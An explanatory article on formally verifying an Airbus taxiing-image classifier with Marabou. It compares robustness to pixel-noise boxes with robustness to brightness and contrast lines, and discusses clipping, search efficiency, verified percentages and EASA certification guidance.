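Most experiments certify either boxes or lines, so results for the two shapes usually come from different networks. In 2024, Elboher and colleagues, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus, tested one classifier against both. They concluded that it was considerably more vulnerable to noise, modelled as a box, than to changes in brightness or contrast, modelled as lines.

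The classifier is a prototype of a system to help pilots during taxiing. Airbus recorded video on 400 flights over two years for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing, which ended in 2020. The researchers cut greyscale crops of 224 by 224 pixels from the taxiing videos, each centred on one object, and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. The network sorts these images into four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative", for crops with no object. It has roughly 8,000 ReLUs and labels 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3 percent). Airbus does not intend to use this network in operation and is developing more robust ones.

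### The formulas for noise, brightness and contrast

The three input regions around an image x are:

- noise: every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i
- brightness: x + b, with b between −β and β
- contrast: μ + c(x − μ), with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ

A brightness change adds the same number b to every pixel. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey level μ, here 0.2585, by a factor c. In both cases the pixels depend linearly on one number, b or c, so the images form a straight line.

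The two-pixel network from the earlier sections outputs "edge" when the pixels differ by more than 0.3. It classifies the patch (0.8, 0.4) as an edge because the difference is 0.4. Brightening doesn't change this difference, but changing the contrast by a factor c makes it 0.4c, and the label flips to "flat" once c falls below 0.75. The patch is therefore robust to contrast changes only for γ below 0.25.

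The researchers used Marabou, a complete verifier that takes boxes as input, so they had to turn each line into a box. For brightness, they added a layer in front of the network, with one input for each pixel and one for b. The layer adds b to every pixel and passes the result to the original network. Fixing the pixel inputs and letting b range from −β to β gives the brightness line, and the same enlarged network works for any image.

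The new layer for contrast has a single input, c, and computes pixel i as c(xᵢ − μ) + μ, where xᵢ − μ is a weight and μ is a constant. Because the image is now part of the weights, every image needs its own network. Elboher and colleagues note that this encoding has no immediate way to include noise, because a verifier that handles only linear operations can't multiply a varying pixel by a varying c. That is true if the noise is added before the contrast change. If it is added afterwards, the pixel is μ + c(xᵢ − μ) + nᵢ, which is linear in c and the noise nᵢ, so one extra input per pixel would be enough. This order also suits weather and lighting, which change the scene before the camera's sensor adds noise.

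### Clipping bends the line

Real pixel values are limited to the range 0 to 1 on the scale used here. When a scene gets brighter, a pixel that has reached 1 stays there while the others continue to rise. The study's formulas leave out this clipping.

Clipping can change the label that the two-pixel network gives the patch (0.5, 0.9) as it brightens. Without clipping, the pixels stay 0.4 apart, and the network outputs "edge" for any b. With clipping, the second pixel stops at 1 when b reaches 0.1. The path through pixel space bends at (0.6, 1), after which the pixels differ by 0.5 − b, and the network outputs "flat" once b exceeds 0.2. A certificate for the straight line would cover images such as (0.8, 1.2), which no camera can record, but miss the overexposed image (0.8, 1), which the network labels "flat".

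Clipping is piecewise linear because max(0, z) is a ReLU and min(1, z) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − z), so two extra layers in front of the network would compute it exactly. The brightness line would become a chain of straight segments with at most two corners per pixel, which either Marabou or ExactLine could handle.

Omitting clipping matters most for wide ranges. At β = 0.5, every pixel whose value isn't exactly 0.5 leaves the valid range of 0 to 1 at one end of the line. At γ = 0.9, a white pixel can reach 1.67. The results for these settings therefore partly concern images that can't exist. Clipping is easier to handle for noise, because cutting a box off at 0 and 1 leaves a smaller box.

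### Noise and brightness together

The brightness encoding keeps an input for every pixel, so it can also combine the two changes. If each pixel input varies by up to ε while b varies by up to β, the region contains every image

x + n + b, with |nᵢ| ≤ ε and |b| ≤ β

This is the noise box swept along the brightness line. With two pixels, it is the hexagon a square covers as it slides along its diagonal.

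The smallest box that contains this shape has radius ε + β, which can be too large to certify. Around (0.5, 0.5), the two-pixel network's smallest margin over the swept region is 0.3 − 2ε for any β, because the brightness term cancels. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.4, that margin is 0.1, so the swept region is robust. The enclosing box has radius 0.5 and is not robust, because it includes the image (1, 0), where the margin is −0.7.

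A swept region has as many dimensions as the image, so it lacks the computational advantage of a line. Elboher and colleagues chose it for its greater realism, since noise and changes in lighting occur together outdoors.

### Skipping queries whose answers are known

The study used five values of ε from 0 to 0.2 and six values of β from 0 to 0.5, giving 30 combinations per image. The regions are nested, so testing every combination is unnecessary. A counterexample in one region also lies in every region that contains it, and a proof for one region also covers every region inside it.

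The search starts at the largest ε, with β = 0, and works as follows:

1. If Marabou proves robustness, every smaller ε at the same β is robust too, and the search moves on to the next larger β.
2. If Marabou finds a counterexample, every larger β at the same ε has one too, and the search moves down to the next smaller ε.

Each call therefore settles the rest of a row or column. When every call gives a definite answer, ten calls are enough for the whole grid. In the experiment, the search made 13,231 calls and deduced the other 59 percent of the answers. It averaged about 12 calls per image, more than ten, probably because a timeout doesn't settle any other setting, so the search has to test smaller values of ε separately.

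At ε = 0.2, the search counted one image as proved with β = 0.1 but two with β = 0.2. The second region contains the first, so a proof for β = 0.2 also covers β = 0.1, and the search seems to have missed this. A query probably timed out at β = 0.1, and the search didn't update that result after succeeding at β = 0.2.

Contrast has only one parameter, so the researchers used binary search over nine values of γ. They first tested all 1,145 images at γ = 0.5. They then tested the 839 robust images at 0.7 and the other 306 at 0.2, and continued to narrow the range. This took 3,915 queries, or about 3.4 per image, which is 62 percent fewer than testing every image at all nine values.

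### The verified percentages

Each query was limited to 6.25 hours and each image to 80 hours in total. The noise-and-brightness analysis exceeded its limit on 48 of the 1,145 correctly classified images, which left 1,097. The next table shows the percentage of these 1,097 that the search proved robust, calculated from the counts in the study's appendix. The first row shows brightness alone, and the first column of results shows noise alone.

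| Noise ε | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 90.1 | 87.3 |
| 0.05 | 21.4 | 17.7 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The contrast percentages use all 1,145 correctly classified images. No contrast query timed out, but five, all at γ = 0.7 or above, returned "unknown" after about a minute. The last column gives the most that any valid pixel can change.

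| Contrast γ | Proved, of 1,145 (%) | Proved, of all 1,342 (%) | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.3 | 82.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 93.0 | 79.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 88.1 | 75.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 82.3 | 70.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 73.3 | 62.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 59.4 | 50.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 42.8 | 36.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 26.9 | 23.0 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 0.67 |

Comparing the two tables requires a common denominator. The 1,097 correctly classified images are about 0.82 of the 1,342 test images, so if a fraction f of them is certified robust, only about 0.82f of all test images are guaranteed a correct and stable label. For brightness at β = 0.5, 87.3 percent becomes 71.4 percent. Among the correctly classified images, the true robust fraction at that setting lies between 83.7 and 87.9 percent, depending on how many of the 48 missing images are robust.

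Noise queries almost certainly caused those 48 omissions, because an image has to reach the 6.25-hour limit about 13 times to use up 80 hours, and brightness queries without noise took only 45 to 84 seconds on average. Checking the 48 images for brightness alone would probably have taken about five hours.

#### Half the answers are missing at the smallest noise level

Individual noise queries often timed out even for the 1,097 remaining images. For noise alone, the table below separates images with counterexamples from those without an answer.

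| Noise ε | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 235 (21.4%) | 325 (29.6%) | 537 (49.0%) |
| 0.1 | 14 (1.3%) | 829 (75.6%) | 254 (23.2%) |
| 0.15 | 4 (0.4%) | 1,036 (94.4%) | 57 (5.2%) |
| 0.2 | 2 (0.2%) | 1,087 (99.1%) | 8 (0.7%) |

At ε = 0.05, the true robust fraction could be anywhere from 21.4 to 70.4 percent, so the lower figure could understate the network's robustness by a factor of three. For brightness alone, all 1,097 images have a definite answer at every setting, so the percentages in the first row are exact. This difference fits the complexity results for low- and high-dimensional regions. Marabou's proofs of robustness to noise alone took about 5 minutes on average at ε = 0.05 and 31 minutes at ε = 0.1.

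### Is the classifier really more vulnerable to noise?

The noise box of radius β contains the brightness line of half-length β, so for any network, the true robust fraction for brightness is at least as high as the one for noise. Clipping doesn't change this, because it never moves a brightened pixel further from its original value.

A similar argument applies to contrast. A contrast change shifts a pixel x by (c − 1)(x − μ), and with μ = 0.2585 no valid pixel is further than 0.7415 from μ. A contrast range γ therefore lies inside a box of radius at most 0.7415γ. For γ = 0.1 this radius is about 0.07, so any image that is robust to noise of 0.1 is also robust to this contrast change.

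So the network could not have been more vulnerable to brightness than to noise at the same radius, and the experiment could only show the size of the gap. The gap is large. At radius 0.1, the network is robust to brightness on 97.8 percent of the 1,097 images and to noise on at most 24.4 percent. At radius 0.2, the figures are 95.2 percent and at most 0.9 percent. The upper limits for noise come from counterexamples, so a better verifier would not close the gap.

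The network withstands brightness changes of up to 0.5 on 87.3 percent of the images, but noise a tenth as large, up to 0.05, on at most 70.4 percent. At these unequal radii, the result doesn't follow from containment, because most of the brightness line lies outside the noise box.

A comparison with a linear classifier suggests that the Airbus network's tenfold gap is not unusual. Suppose the linear classifier's margin gives pixel i the weight aᵢ. Noise can lower the margin by ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …), while brightness can lower it by only β|a₁ + a₂ + …|, where positive and negative weights cancel. If the 1,024 weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the second sum is on average 32 times smaller than the first (32 is the square root of 1,024), so the classifier would typically withstand brightness changes roughly 32 times as large as noise. A trained network isn't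 linear and its weights aren't independent, so 32 is only a rough guide.

#### Worst-case noise and camera noise

Elboher and colleagues find the results somewhat reassuring because engineers can reduce sensor noise and learn a camera's characteristics, but can't control the weather or the time of day. The brightness results support this view to some extent, even without a comparison with noise. But small changes that could plausibly occur on an airfield still alter some labels. A uniform brightness change of at most 0.1 changes the label of 24 of the 1,097 images, and a contrast change of at most 10 percent changes the label of 42 of the 1,145.

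A classifier that fails on a noise box may still rarely make errors with a real noisy camera. The one pattern that causes the failure may need hundreds of pixels to change in exactly the right directions, and random sensor noise is very unlikely to produce it. The box also applies to the image after shrinking. If shrinking averages each block of 7 by 7 original pixels, it makes independent sensor noise about seven times weaker but leaves a brightness change at full strength. Measuring how often a noisy camera leads to errors would require a different test, with noise drawn at random from a model of the camera.

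#### Brightness matters more when there is noise

The study's appendix describes the effect of brightness as minor, which fits the first row of the table better than the second. At ε = 0.05, raising β from 0 to 0.4 cuts the number of proved images from 235 to 69 and raises the number with counterexamples from 325 to 533, an increase of 208, compared with 109 for the same brightness range without noise. Some of the 208 images may have had counterexamples at β = 0 that the verifier didn't find in time, so the true increase could be smaller.

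An image can pass separate tests for noise and brightness but fail when both change, so the combined queries add information that neither shape gives alone. The published counts for these queries contain at least one error. For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the appendix lists 1,093 images with counterexamples and 52 proved, which adds up to 1,145, more than the total of 1,097 images.

#### Brightness against contrast

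The researchers also conclude that the network is about equally robust to brightness and contrast. Neither line contains the other, so the result isn't determined in advance, unlike in the comparison with noise. But equal values of β and γ can represent very different changes to an image, because the two measure different things.

By one measure, the largest change to any pixel, contrast is the more harmful change. At γ = 0.5, no valid pixel changes by more than 0.37, and the network is robust on 73.3 percent of the correctly classified images. At β = 0.4, every pixel can change by 0.4, and the network is robust on at least 86.3 percent of the same images, even if all 48 missing images are counted as failures.

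Some of that harm is unavoidable. At γ = 1, the line would include c = 0, which turns every image into the same uniform grey. The network can give this grey image only one label, so no image from the other three classes could be robust. At γ = 0.9, the object may keep only a tenth of its original contrast. A person might not see it either, so a low verified fraction for very wide contrast ranges isn't necessarily a fault in the network.

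### Newer work and aviation guidance

Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of a pixel box and a brightness line on one classifier in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work is *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, which compares regions with and without added image changes for two driving networks. One of its settings scales brightness to between 80 and 120 percent of the original. In pixel space this is the contrast formula with μ = 0 and γ = 0.2, although the verifier works on regions of a learned latent space. Both networks met every specification without the added changes. With them, NvidiaNet failed one specification for both brightness and motion blur, while a ResNet18 did somewhat better. Each verification took under a second. The regions come from a generator, so these results don't show how robust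 either network is to independent pixel noise.

In Europe, a system like the Airbus classifier would need approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the conditions its developers intend it to work in. This evidence includes robustness testing, verification, performance monitoring and checks on the training data. The amount required should depend on the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A classifier that only points out objects to pilots would probably belong to EASA's Level 1, which covers AI that assists people.

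The conference paper prescribes no input region, radius or minimum verified fraction, so an applicant would have to explain why a given range matters. This is easier for brightness, because engineers can measure how much the light varies at the airports where the system will operate and choose β accordingly. A noise radius of 0.05 isn't directly linked to operating conditions unless it comes from measurements of the camera.

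The rules are still in preparation. EASA published updated guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and on 3 June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of the guidance. According to EASA's summary of the November proposal, the framework should maintain the current level of safety and could later extend to further areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific areas of aviation.

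EASA has also funded research on testing the robustness of machine-learning models, in the Machine Learning Application Approval project. According to the project's report, published by EASA, more research is needed to find efficient and practicable ways for applicants to show that they comply with several parts of the guidance. For the Airbus prototype, lines are much closer to practicable than boxes. Marabou usually settled a brightness query, which uses a line, in about a minute, but for noise, which uses a box, it left almost half the images undecided at the smallest radius.
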